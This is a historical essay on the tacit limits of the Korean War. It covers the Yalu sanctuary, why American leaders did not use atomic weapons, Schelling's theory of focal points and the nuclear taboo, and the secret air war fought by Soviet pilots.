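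Clark's reasoning shows how this limit could have broken down even if nobody wanted a wider war. If the side that strikes first can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground, each side has a reason to attack as soon as it suspects the other is about to. The Joint Chiefs agreed with his assessment of the threat but did not give him the authority. On 18 February they directed him to report the facts and his recommendation at once, so that they could decide.

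American officials were also considering ending the limit themselves. In September 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1952) told their Pacific commanders that if the armistice talks failed, it might become advisable to remove every restriction except those against attacking the Soviet Union itself and against using atomic or chemical weapons beyond what Washington had already authorised. The options included bombing airfields, attacking transport and communications centres in China and Manchuria, and blockading the Chinese coast. State Department records show that on 20 May 1953, two months before the armistice, the National Security Council adopted a similar plan as a guide in case the war required stronger action. It included air and naval attacks on China and Manchuria and an offensive to the waist of Korea.

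### Why the river held when other lines moved

The 38th parallel and the peninsula's narrow waist also stood out on the map, but armies crossed both, so the Yalu can't have held as a limit only because it was obvious. The main difference was that an American army that crossed the parallel was still fighting in Korea, while an air force that bombed Manchuria would be attacking China, which had a treaty with the Soviet Union.

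American officials disagreed about the size of this risk. In November 1950 the CIA thought that air attacks north of the Yalu would probably not start a general war by themselves, though they would bring more Chinese into the fighting. MacArthur was more pessimistic at first. On 14 November he told his political adviser that if his coming offensive failed, he saw no alternative to bombing key points in Manchuria, and that the Soviet Union would then almost certainly enter the war. Three months later he asked for permission to bomb there anyway.

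The Joint Chiefs' message of September 1952 also suggests that the expected consequences of crossing a border mattered more than how clear the border was. The Chinese and Soviet borders were equally easy to find on a map. The Joint Chiefs were prepared to cross the Chinese border if the talks failed, but not the Soviet one, and the obvious explanation is that they feared war with the Soviet Union more than a larger war with China.

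Clarity still helped the limit hold, apart from the consequences of crossing it. MacArthur had explained away the restriction on ground troops near the border, but he could not reinterpret an order not to attack China in the same way. Anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Washington, where the State Department could object and the president had to approve it. That also gave the allies time to object, as they did with hot pursuit.

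The river was also the one American limit that Washington had repeatedly described in public, in its notes to the United Nations, its apology to Moscow and Truman's statement. There is at least a hint that the other side had come to expect Washington to observe it. A week after Truman dismissed MacArthur, Rusk told the Joint Chiefs about an editorial in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. It presented the dismissal as a cover for a failed attempt to attack China, which interested Rusk because it implied that the Americans would not attack now. The evidence is thin, since it is one American official's reading of one piece of propaganda, but Rusk was looking for the kind of expectation that a tacit bargain depends on.

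The limit also became easier to keep as the war moved south. In November 1950 the MiGs and the Chinese supply depots were just behind the battlefield. By 1 March 1951 MacArthur himself was pointing out that the enemy had to fight 350 miles from its base, with American aircraft attacking the roads in between. Most of the route to the front now lay outside the Manchurian sanctuary, although the sanctuary still protected the airfields.

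## Why atomic weapons were not used in Korea

The United States also kept its atomic weapons out of the war, although Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to treat them like any other weapon. Schelling discussed this kind of restraint in Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*. By then the United States had atomic weapons small enough for ground troops to use, and some people argued that a small, accurate one was just another form of artillery. Schelling agreed that this described what the weapons could do, but he thought it had little to do with whether two enemies could recognise a limit on using them.

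Schelling wrote that atomic weapons were different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different". Other limits have no basis in physical effects either. The land just north of the border between Iran and the Soviet Union is much like the land just south of it, and an economist could argue that sending an ally aircraft is no different from sending soldiers. Governments still react strongly when an enemy crosses a border or a new country's troops join a war.

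He also doubted that any limit short of complete non-use would work, for the same reason he distrusted other limits of degree. Atomic weapons came in a continuous range of sizes, and armies could deliver them in many ways against many sorts of target. As a test, he suggested that several people each write down a limit on atomic weapons without consulting each other, and win a prize if their limits matched. They could mention size, targets, warnings or anything else. He predicted that simple limits would match, but that more elaborate ones would have few matches or none.

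Schelling gave no results for this test, and the answer is less certain than he implied. His rules also allowed "no limits at all", which is as simple as "no atomic weapons". Another simple rule is to use them only if the other side does so first. "No atomic weapons" probably stands out among these because of the tradition of not using them, so his argument depends on that tradition existing. When the Korean War began, the tradition was less than five years old, and the only two atomic bombs used in war had destroyed Japanese cities.

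Schelling also worried about later wars. Each side keeps to a limit such as not using atomic weapons because it expects the other to, and a single use of them would give both a reason to stop expecting it. He wrote that the limit would then be "substantially discredited for all time". He imagined the United States using atomic weapons to defend Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that the Chinese Nationalists held. The two sides would be fighting over the island and, more importantly, over the rules for every later atomic war. China or the Soviet Union might answer with atomic weapons to avoid accepting a submissive role, even if this did nothing to win the island.

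"For all time" seems too strong, because the limit on poison gas developed after armies had used it in the First World War. But a treaty and two decades helped establish that limit, and a government considering the use of one small atomic bomb could not count on either.

### What Truman decided

At his first wartime meeting, on the evening of 25 June 1950, Truman asked General Vandenberg whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said that this would take atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war. Nobody present objected, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988). The United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets, but it had stationed none of those aircraft abroad.

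In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and ten more to Guam. The planes carried atomic bombs without their nuclear cores. He seems to have wanted to show resolve without provoking anyone. That month, State Department planners advised using the bomb in Korea only if China or the Soviet Union entered the fighting and the bomb promised decisive success. China entered the war in the autumn, but American officials never agreed that the bomb would be decisive.

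On 30 November, with the United Nations army in retreat, Truman told reporters that the use of atomic weapons had always been under active consideration. He added that the commander in the field would be in charge of them, which seemed to leave the decision to MacArthur. The White House clarified that only the president could authorise their use, but Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, was already alarmed enough to fly to Washington.

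Before the talks began on 4 December, the Joint Chiefs recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using atomic weapons in Korea, unless it needed them to protect an evacuation or prevent a "major military disaster". Truman resisted giving the British a share in the decision. Dingman doubts that Attlee's visit restrained him. Military planners had already decided that defending a retreating army was the only sensible use for the bomb in Korea, and after visiting the front, General Collins said he saw no need for it. State Department officials had also concluded in November that using it would divide the United Nations, reduce respect for the United States in Asia and perhaps lead to war with China.

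The argument came up again at a National Security Council meeting in January 1951. Stuart Symington, who ran the government's resources board, called the bomb America's "political ace". Acheson answered that it was a "political liability" that would scare the allies to death without worrying the Soviet Union.

Truman's policy was to use no atomic weapons unless there was a disaster. Disaster is a matter of degree, so the Chinese could not have known how badly an American retreat had to go before Washington considered it a disaster.

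Truman went furthest toward using atomic weapons in April 1951. On 6 April he told Gordon Dean, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that enemy aircraft were parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria and that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok. He said he feared a combined attack on the army in Korea and its sea route to Japan. He transferred nine complete atomic bombs to the air force and ordered bombers to take them across the Pacific. They were the first complete atomic weapons the United States had sent abroad since 1945. Truman told Dean that he was not giving permission to drop them and did not want them wasted on indecisive targets in Korea.

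Dingman points out that intelligence reports at the time were less alarming than what Truman told Dean. Truman was also about to dismiss MacArthur and needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Bradley argued to the other chiefs that Washington had to trust its field commander completely if atomic operations might be coming. The bombs went to Guam and returned to the United States in late June.

In the spring of 1951, Washington gave Ridgway qualified authority to answer a major air attack from outside Korea with atomic strikes. American officials had already made sparing the Manchurian airfields conditional on there being no such attack, so a Chinese air offensive that spring could have ended both limits at once.

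### Eisenhower and the "tabu"

Truman had come to see atomic bombs as weapons of last resort, but Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, saw them differently. He told a news conference in 1955 that one could use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet", according to the History News Network. The rules he inherited still allowed their use in Korea only to avert a military disaster, and only with his approval.

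Eisenhower first proposed using atomic weapons on 11 February 1953. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), General Clark had reported that Kaesong, where the armistice talks had begun, was full of enemy troops and supplies. The two sides had agreed not to attack a zone of about 28 square miles there. Eisenhower thought it would make a good target for tactical atomic weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Bradley was willing to talk to the allies about ending Kaesong's immunity but thought it unwise to mention atomic weapons yet.

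Dulles, the new secretary of state, complained at the same meeting that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. He wanted to break down what he called a "false distinction". Eisenhower suggested that if the allies objected to using atomic weapons, Washington could ask them for the three or more divisions it would need instead. But in the end he ruled out discussing weapons with the allies for the time being.

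The army was unconvinced for a different reason. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from a meeting with the Joint Chiefs in late March records that Collins was very sceptical about using atomic weapons on the battlefield in Korea. The enemy had dug in deeply along a 150-mile front, and tests the week before had shown that well-entrenched men could survive quite close to an explosion. His own side was a much better target, because one bomb in Pusan harbour could seriously damage the army's position and a fleet landing troops would be even more exposed. Vandenberg hoped that if the United States used atomic weapons, it would use them on the bases in Manchuria, where they would work.

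Nitze told the same meeting that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using atomic weapons. The State Department wanted to know whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. If the bombs failed to do much in Korea, he argued, the rest of the American stockpile would frighten people less, and the allies would be angry about an attack that had not even worked. The Soviet Union might also retaliate in kind.

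Eisenhower admitted on 31 March that Korea had few good tactical targets for atomic weapons, according to the minutes of the National Security Council. He still thought they would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory and a line at the waist of the peninsula. Deane Malott, one of the civilian consultants at the meeting, wanted to use "a couple". Eisenhower said that perhaps they should, but that the allies would take it very badly because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. He and Dulles agreed that somehow they would have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles conceded that they could not use an atomic weapon in the present state of world opinion.

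This was roughly what Schelling later described as eroding the distinction between atomic and conventional weapons. He suggested that a government wanting to be free to use atomic weapons could make them seem more ordinary in peacetime, for example by using them to move earth on construction projects. Talks about a test ban would have the opposite effect.

*Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), a National Security Council staff paper, set out six options in early April. Three stayed inside Korea and three extended the war to China. All except the mildest left open whether to use atomic weapons. The staff thought these weapons could remove threats to the army more quickly and cheaply than conventional ones. But using them would set a precedent that favoured the enemy, since the ports and airfields on the American side were generally better targets. Any worthwhile strategic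 use would also mean fighting outside Korea.

Eisenhower still looked for a way to use atomic weapons within Korea. On 6 May he asked whether the North Korean airfields might be a place to test an atomic bomb, and said that they had to consider it "simply another weapon in our arsenal". According to the National Security Council minutes, Bradley doubted that the airfields would be useful targets. A week later Eisenhower asked about bombs that penetrated the ground before exploding, and suggested that atomic weapons might be cheaper to use against dugouts than conventional ammunition shipped across the Pacific. General John Hull, briefing the Council for the Joint Chiefs, said that tests of a penetrating bomb in Nevada had produced something like an earthquake, but that the bomb might not kill enough soldiers or destroy enough equipment to justify using it.

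The Joint Chiefs were more interested in a wider war. At the same meeting on 13 May, their representatives said that operations outside Korea could not really succeed without atomic weapons, and would require a considerable number of them. Walter Bedell Smith, standing in for Dulles, expected the European alliance to fall apart temporarily if the United States attacked China, though he thought a quick victory would bring most allies back. Eisenhower answered that the United States desperately needed to keep those allies.

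The Joint Chiefs' plan for a wider war, which the National Security Council adopted as a guide on 20 May, also relied on atomic weapons. Eisenhower said his one great anxiety was that the Soviet air force would attack Japan's almost defenceless cities. He asked what the United States would have to do to be ready by May 1954, and proposed quietly introducing the allies to the idea in the meantime. The armistice came ten weeks later, so he never had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

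### Why the bombs stayed at home

A shortage of bombs might explain some of the caution of 1950, when the United States had to keep enough for a possible war with the Soviet Union. It is a weaker explanation for 1953, because the stockpile had grown more than fivefold since the start of the war. Dingman cites a handwritten note on a June 1953 Defense Department document that put the stockpile at 1,600, though the Council's staff still worried about using up too many.

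The poor targets in Korea explain more. Bradley, Collins and Hull all discouraged atomic attacks there on practical grounds, and Eisenhower dropped each suggestion after hearing their doubts. The Joint Chiefs did think the bombs would be very useful in Manchuria, but Washington was reluctant to cross that border. The limit at the Yalu probably did a lot to protect the limit on atomic weapons, because it kept the fighting where the bombs were least useful and the United States gave up less by not using them.

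The main worry about a wider war was Soviet retaliation. In 1950 Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions, but Pusan and Japan were much closer. Eisenhower thought speed would reduce the danger of Soviet intervention, so he did not consider that danger prohibitive. Fear of the Soviet Union better explains why he was slow to approve attacks on China than why he did not drop an atomic bomb on Kaesong.

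The allies' opposition weighed on Eisenhower throughout the discussions, but he never treated it as a veto. In May 1953 he planned to win them over gradually. Dingman thinks London's objections also restrained Truman less than the British hoped. The allies had strategic as well as moral reasons for objecting, but their opposition was probably more a reason to delay using atomic weapons than to rule them out.

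The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known case that morality mattered. Tannenwald (1999) argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence was a wrong or incomplete explanation of why nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that they might have been used more without the stigma attached to them. She uses "taboo" to mean the belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons first, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945.

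Tannenwald's better example in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) is Truman, who halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki because he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. He later kept the bombs under civilian control, explaining that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and other unarmed people. Some of his officials shared this concern. Emmerson, for example, warned Rusk that an atomic attack on another Asian population would seriously damage America's moral position.

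The 1953 record gives only partial support to the argument that a taboo kept the United States from using atomic weapons in Korea. Eisenhower and Dulles showed little sign of believing in a taboo, and they discussed how to get rid of it. Yet Dulles admitted on 31 March that opinion abroad made the bomb unusable for the moment. A norm can restrain leaders who reject it, as long as people whose support they need accept it. It is harder to tell how strongly the taboo restrained Eisenhower and Dulles, because they also lacked good targets. Showing that it was decisive would require a case in which Eisenhower believed a bomb would work, was prepared for the military risks and still refused to use it, and the minutes contain no such case.

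In a tacit limit of the kind Schelling described, each side holds back because it expects the other to. China had no atomic weapons, so the United States could share such a limit only with the Soviet Union, which was not openly fighting. Collins came closest to Schelling's reasoning when he warned about Pusan, because he thought the Americans had more to lose than the enemy if both sides started using atomic weapons. The staff made the same point when they warned about setting a precedent.

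The minutes do not record anyone making Schelling's central argument, that one small bomb would leave no obvious place to stop. Eisenhower proposed just this kind of limited use, against Kaesong and the airfields, and his advisers replied that the targets were poor or that the allies would object. The minutes are only summaries, so someone may have made this argument, but it was evidently not the main concern.

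Schelling's theory still helps explain why American officials argued much more about whether to use atomic weapons at all than about how large a bomb they could get away with. Dulles saw that other governments put every atomic weapon in one category, whatever its size, and he wanted to change this before the United States used one.

Tannenwald objects that focal points are "not natural or intrinsic", so people had to create the distinction before they could rely on it. She traces it partly to Truman's rules on custody and partly to the United Nations, whose arms commission defined a separate class of weapons of mass destruction in 1948. The Soviet Union also campaigned for a ban, which suited it while the United States was ahead. A communist-led organisation launched a petition in 1950 that 500 million people signed. This history fits Dulles's complaint about Soviet success better than the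 idea that governments simply noticed an obvious line. Schelling would not necessarily disagree, since he also thought the distinction was a tradition. But his theory explains much less about how people came to recognise such a line than about why it is useful once they do.

### Did atomic threats end the war?

In January 1956 Dulles told *Life* magazine that he had given Beijing an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use atomic weapons if the armistice talks did not progress. He thought it fair to infer that the warning had worked. If he was right, the United States ended the war by threatening to break the limit on atomic weapons, and the lesson of Korea would be very different.

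Dingman compared this story with the records and found little sign of such a warning. Dulles supposedly sent it through Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, whom he met in New Delhi on 21 and 22 May 1953. According to the American account of the first meeting, Dulles said that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might extend the area of conflict. He added that only crazy people could think Americans wanted to prolong the war. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop. He did not mention atomic weapons. A few days later the American ambassador in Moscow said only that failure would create a situation that Washington was "seeking most earnestly to avoid".

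The movements of the weapons do not fit Dulles's story either.

| Period | What the United States sent abroad |
|---|---|
| July 1950 | B-29s to Britain, with atomic bombs lacking their cores |
| Summer 1950 | Ten B-29s to Guam, with atomic bombs lacking their cores |
| April to June 1951 | Bombers and nine complete atomic bombs to Guam |
| January to July 1953 | Nothing that Dingman could connect to a threat |

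The clearest atomic threat came in 1951, two years before the armistice, when the United States sent atomic bombs to Guam. It had no obvious effect. The Chinese launched their largest ground offensive soon after the bombs left, and may not have known about them. Armistice talks began that July, but Dingman thinks the failure of the Chinese offensives was a likelier reason than the bombs. In February 1953, the Joint Chiefs rejected Clark's request to send atomic weapons across the Pacific again, and did not tell him that he had no complete ones nearby. Eisenhower approved an overseas deployment in June, but the armed forces did not carry it out immediately, and he does not seem to have meant it as a signal.

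The timing also weakens Dulles's account. The last big dispute at the talks was whether to send prisoners home against their will. China accepted the principle of voluntary return, with qualifications, on 30 March, more than seven weeks before Dulles met Nehru. Stalin had died earlier that month, and his successors seemed readier for a settlement. Dingman thinks the mild American approach in May may have helped too, because the communist negotiators accepted some of the new American terms a few days later and agreed to bargain over others.

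Dingman's evidence is strong against the claim that Washington made an explicit threat, but weaker against the idea that China feared the bomb anyway. Some historians think a threat was unnecessary because Beijing already knew about America's atomic strength and might have guessed that Eisenhower would use it. Eisenhower had also hinted at a Council meeting in April that he might let foreign intelligence officers piece together signs of an atomic deployment. Dingman found no sign that anyone acted on this, but an ambassador who travelled with Dulles told him that Dulles had considered it particularly important to get a message to Beijing through Nehru.

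There were reasons to take a general threat of escalation seriously. Dingman, citing the historian Rosemary Foot, notes that two-thirds of Americans were ready for "strong steps" to end the war. The Council's plan of 20 May would also have been no bluff if the talks had collapsed and Eisenhower had kept to it. Historians need evidence from Beijing and Moscow, not just American records, to find out whether fear of atomic weapons changed the communist position. For now, the safest conclusion is that Dulles exaggerated and that the armistice is poor evidence for the value of atomic threats.

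### How non-use became a precedent

Washington still did not accept the distinction after the armistice. Tannenwald (2009), in *The Korean War*, quotes Dulles saying in October 1953 that "somehow or other" the administration had to remove the taboo. In December he told the National Security Council that the British and French stubbornly resisted any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the communists restarted the war. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them.

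He was wrong, perhaps partly because governments had already fought one major war without using atomic weapons. Tannenwald argues that repeated non-use can turn into a convention and then an obligation, whatever the original reasons for it. Collins may have opposed using atomic weapons in Korea because the enemy was well dug in, but later governments inherited the example of a war in which the United States had accepted a stalemate without using them. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* likewise treats the decision as the precedent for the later tradition, but stresses that the case for using them was stronger than most people now realise.

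American leaders faced a similar choice in Vietnam. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* reports that officials discussed nuclear weapons at intervals until 1972, and that some military and political leaders thought tactical ones would be useful or even necessary if the war expanded. The United States did not use them. By then the precedent of non-use was older, but the Soviet Union could also do far more damage in return, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the taboo and how much from deterrence.

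In his 1980 preface, Schelling was thankful that Appendix A was not out of date. It assumed that nobody had used atomic weapons since Nagasaki, and that was still true in 1980. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, he said the most spectacular event of the previous half-century was "one that did not occur", and asked whether the world could go another six decades without using these weapons.

Researchers have since tried to measure how strong the tradition is, mostly by asking the public about hypothetical attacks. In a 2013 survey experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear strike on al-Qaeda and found little evidence that moral objections to nuclear weapons as such held people back (discussed in Goddard and Larkin, *Nuclear Shibboleths*, 2025). Later surveys in Britain, France and Israel had similar results. People generally preferred conventional weapons but were willing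 to support nuclear ones that worked better, and this support fell as civilian deaths rose.

Other work has been more encouraging. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the 2013 experiment with questions about ethics and international law, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly reduced support for a strike. In a study of Cold War wargames, Pauly found that elite players worried about both retaliation and looking like warmongers. These players are probably a better guide than the public to what a government would do, though their decisions were also hypothetical.

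Goddard and Larkin pay particular attention to accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons, which revive the old claim that a small enough bomb is just another weapon. A bomb that kills few civilians could weaken the limit if people object to nuclear weapons mainly because of civilian deaths, but not if they object to anything nuclear. Goddard and Larkin add that norms change as people argue about them, so a government could even cite the duty to spare civilians as a reason for choosing a precise nuclear weapon. Dulles had tried to change opinion of nuclear weapons as a whole, but a government today might find it easier to argue for an exception.

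Schelling's argument would apply to that exception whatever the public thought of it, because the next government would still have to decide how small and accurate a bomb must be to qualify. The surveys do not really test this argument, because they mostly measure whether people would approve of an attack, while a tacit limit depends on what rival leaders expect of each other after one. Those expectations have become more important since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and President Putin began using nuclear threats to discourage Western support for Kyiv.

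## What China and the Soviet Union held back, and whether the limits were a bargain

A tacit bargain needs two sides, and most of the evidence so far has come from Washington. Schelling thought the communist side had held back too. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, he wrote that it did not attack bases in Japan, attack American ships at sea except with guns on shore, or bomb anything in South Korea, "especially the vital area of Pusan".

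If he was right, each side had a sanctuary. The Americans spared Manchuria, while China and the Soviet Union spared the ports and bases that supplied the United Nations army. But an enemy may also leave a target alone because it can't reach it. Schelling had no Chinese or Soviet records to check, and neither did the political scientist Morton Halperin, whose *The Limiting Process in the Korean War* (1963) was an early study of how the limits came about. Both had to infer communist motives largely from what communist forces did.

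### What the communist forces attacked

Schelling's list needs some corrections.

| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| South Korea | North Korean aircraft attacked airfields near Seoul in June 1950. Later, slow biplanes raided at night. |
| Pusan | The North Korean army tried to capture it in 1950, but there was no bombing campaign against it. |
| Ships | Shore guns fired on them, two North Korean aircraft attacked cruisers at Inchon in September 1950, and mines sank four American minesweepers and a tug. |
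| Bases in Japan | No attacks |

The mines had the greatest effect, keeping MacArthur's landing force off Wonsan in October 1950 for days after South Korean troops had taken the city by land. The biplanes were Po-2s, a Soviet model from the 1920s. *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War* (Zhang, 2002), a study based on Chinese and Soviet records, calls their use the only communist air tactic that bothered the United Nations forces in the last months of the war.

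North Korea seems to have attacked whatever it could reach, and it lost most of its air force in the first month. So the list makes more sense as a description of what China and the Soviet Union did not attack, since they had the modern aircraft.

### Why Chinese bombers did not go south

China had planned to do much more in the air. In December 1950 Mao approved a plan for the air force to support his troops at the front, with about 360 aircraft by the following April and 1,300 by the end of 1951. The MiG-15 had a short range, so the plan depended on airfields inside Korea. Zhang reports that China spent about two million days of labour on these airfields and shipped in 30,000 tons of cement. United Nations aircraft attacked them 72 times. When the last one was finished in July, the Chinese realised that the airfields were too far from bases in China to be supported from there. Beijing shelved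 the plan in December 1951, and its MiGs kept flying from Manchuria, with a reach of about 150 miles.

Beijing tried very hard to get its aircraft over the front and failed. An American who saw none there might have mistaken that failure for a deliberate limit.

The bombers support Schelling's argument better. In the spring of 1951 Beijing committed two bomber divisions to Korea, mainly to attack American warships off the coast and the airfields at Seoul. On 8 February 1952 three Tu-2s, propeller-driven bombers, were about to take off for Kimpo airfield near Seoul when Zhou Enlai, in Beijing, called off the raid. After March, China gradually released its bomber units from duty in Korea.

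Zhang writes that Beijing was acting "in a reciprocal fashion", sparing the American safe haven in the South because Washington did not bomb across the Yalu. This is the best Chinese evidence for a bargain, but it is partly his inference. He says only that Chinese leaders "seemed aware" of the American restriction, and he quotes no document in which Zhou gave it as his reason. Zhou could also have held back because American fighters had shot down several Tu-2s on their way to bomb an island off North Korea the previous November, or because the armistice talks were making progress.

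The question came up again after the Americans bombed the North Korean power stations in June 1952. Kim Il Sung asked Mao to consider sending bombers at night to attack airfields, warehouses and barracks in the South. Zhou took the question to Moscow. According to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between I.V. Stalin and Zhou Enlai* (1952), Stalin answered on 20 August that the air force belonged to the state and that Chinese volunteers should not use state planes. In October a North Korean general asked the Chinese air commander on the Yalu whether he could bomb Seoul. The commander had no authority from Beijing and agreed only that North Korean pilots could keep flying their biplanes at night.

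The communist governments discussed bombing the South, but China and the Soviet Union decided against it. Zhang thinks cost was a reason, along with fear of a wider war. Escalation would have given China and North Korea grounds to ask Moscow for more weapons. In 1951 Moscow agreed to equip sixteen Chinese divisions, but by April 1952 it had delivered enough for only four.

China could not seriously attack Japan, but the Soviet Union had air bases within range. A Soviet attack on American bases in Japan would probably have meant war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Zhang's evidence suggests that Stalin went to great trouble to avoid that. The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War* quotes him telling Mao in October 1950 that if war was inevitable, "then let it be waged now", but he was trying to persuade China to do the fighting.

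### What the "volunteer" label did

When Stalin said that volunteers should not use state planes, he was relying on the fiction, by then nearly two years old, that the Chinese troops in Korea were volunteers. On 1 October 1950, with the North Korean army collapsing, Stalin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram, Filippov [Stalin] to Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai (via Roshchin)*, suggested that Mao send at least five or six divisions, which "could be considered as volunteers" under Chinese command.

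Mao had also been thinking of volunteers, but he doubted that the name would protect China. In a reply that the Soviet ambassador forwarded (Roshchin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov [Stalin]*), he wrote that sending a few volunteer divisions would most likely provoke open conflict with the United States and could drag in the Soviet Union. He changed his mind within the week and told Stalin, in another message that Roshchin (1950) forwarded, that he had appointed Peng Dehuai to command.

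China could not pass off an army of 300,000 as individual volunteers for long. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), the political scientist Dan Reiter points out that a force small enough to keep secret would have been too small to rescue North Korea. China hid its troops long enough to surprise MacArthur, but it had to accept that the Americans would then know whom they were fighting.

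The label was probably useful mainly for diplomacy. It let Beijing fight the Americans without declaring war on them, which made it easier for Washington to keep its response inside Korea. It also gave Moscow more room to argue that its treaty with China did not oblige it to join the war.

The volunteer label also restricted China. Stalin told Kim, Zhou and Peng in Moscow on 4 September 1952 that it was difficult for China to use its aircraft, because everyone could then say that these were government troops, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between Stalin, Kim Il Sung, Pak Heon-yeong* (1952). "Volunteers do not have their own aircraft", he said. A man with a rifle might plausibly have volunteered, but only a state could have a bomber division. This limit of kind came from the two governments' public account of the war.

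They did not apply it consistently. Chinese pilots had been flying MiGs over North Korea since the autumn of 1951. At the same meeting, Stalin offered China and North Korea a division of jet bombers each and said that Kim needed Korean aircraft. He may have objected less to the bombing than to China doing it openly.

### Soviet pilots in Chinese uniforms

The Soviet Union could hide its part in the war better than China could, because pilots are few and hard to see. A historian quoted by Korean War Educator, a site for veterans and teachers, says that the only enemy airmen over North Korea from November 1950 until the autumn of 1951 were Soviet. About 72,000 Soviet personnel served in the war, including 5,000 pilots, and many of the rest manned anti-aircraft guns.

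They had a large effect on the fighting. On 12 April 1951 as many as 70 MiGs met 48 American bombers near the Yalu bridges, shot down three and badly damaged seven. On 23 October about 150 MiGs attacked eight bombers and their escorts over Namsi, and the Americans lost three of the bombers. They flew their last daylight bomber raid of the war five days later.

Stalin tried to conceal all of this. Zhang describes Soviet pilots in Chinese uniforms flying planes with North Korean markings. They had orders not to speak Russian over the radio, fly over the sea or go close to the front line. The limits on where they flew were meant to keep the Americans from capturing them, since a captured pilot could have exposed the Soviet role. *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh was shot down in May 1951, landed in UN-held territory and shot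 himself to avoid capture.

These rules hampered China's forces considerably. Peng had asked the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing to extend air cover over his supply lines as far as the 38th parallel, and the adviser refused. In March 1951 Stalin agreed to move two air divisions into North Korea, but they needed the airfields that the Americans kept bombing. Stalin chose to keep his pilots away from the front and the sea, but American bombing also limited how far south they could operate.

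The disguise did not fool American intelligence for long. On 30 March 1951 the CIA (1951) reported the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in combat, based on intercepted radio conversations in excellent Russian. It expected the Soviet Union to do no more than protect Chinese and North Korean supply lines. By August, the CIA (1951) had stated in another report that every pilot and ground controller heard on the enemy's interception network had been Russian. An intelligence estimate of July 1952 concluded that "a de facto air war" existed between the United Nations and the Soviet Union.

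The US government told the public none of this. The Washington Times (2003) accuses General Vandenberg of taking "gross liberties with the truth". Nitze later explained that the public would have demanded retaliation, and "we did not want war with the Soviets". The historian Kathryn Weathersby similarly told American RadioWorks that Truman deliberately went along with the fiction that the pilots were Chinese.

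Korean War Educator adds that an American reporter confirmed the Russian presence in 1951 and that a general admitted it. Both governments continued to deny it.

### Why enemies might keep each other's secrets

The political scientist Austin Carson has tried to explain this cooperation, first in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and then in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). The usual reasons for government secrecy, to surprise an enemy or to avoid criticism from voters who oppose a war, don't explain why Washington would keep Moscow's secret.

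Carson argues that secrecy helps prevent two kinds of escalation. A leader whose public learns that Russians are killing American airmen may have to retaliate against his own wishes, and secrecy keeps the public from finding out. A government may also read a rival's move as a sign that the rival no longer cares about limits. If the rival hides the move from the public, the government can see that the rival is trying to keep the incident small. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre. The adversaries act out a limited war on stage and go beyond its limits backstage, where they can see each other but the audience cannot see them.

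Both sides hid some of their fighting in Korea. Soviet airmen fought Americans almost daily, and American fighters secretly crossed the Yalu. John Glenn, later an astronaut, flew there near the end of the war and remembered that pilots could cross in "hot pursuit", which they "liberally interpreted".

The secrecy also covered a fight that broke the usual Soviet pattern. On 18 November 1952, seven or eight MiGs from Vladivostok attacked three jets from the American carrier *Oriskany*. A radarman on the ship said the Americans destroyed or damaged five of the MiGs. Neither government used the fight as a reason to widen the war.

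This fits poorly with a simple version of Schelling's theory, in which a limit holds because both sides can see a breach. Both sides constantly saw breaches and let them pass. They preserved a different limit, which was not to admit openly that the two powers were at war with each other.

But the secret war supports another of Schelling's arguments. In 1966 he discussed the belief that any organised combat between Soviet and American troops would mean general war, and said it was hard to see how even a strong belief could make this true. He wrote as if nobody had tested it, but the two countries' air forces had fought each other for more than two years without starting a general war. The secrecy may be part of the reason.

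Washington had a second motive for silence. Its best evidence came from listening to Soviet radio traffic, and publishing that evidence would have given Moscow a reason to change its procedures. Nitze's explanation suggests that fear of public anger also mattered, but he gave it long afterwards. It is hard to say how much each motive contributed.

Carson tested his theory on sixteen interventions in several wars and judged that twelve fitted it. Contributors to the roundtable raised two objections that apply to Korea. John Schuessler thinks the theory depends on moderate stakes, because a government that can't tolerate defeat may prefer a much larger war. Stalin could accept a stalemate in Korea, but he might have behaved differently over something he valued more. Jessica Weeks suggests that dictatorships may find it easier both to take military risks and to hide them, so their secrecy may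 be weaker evidence that they feared escalation than Carson thinks.

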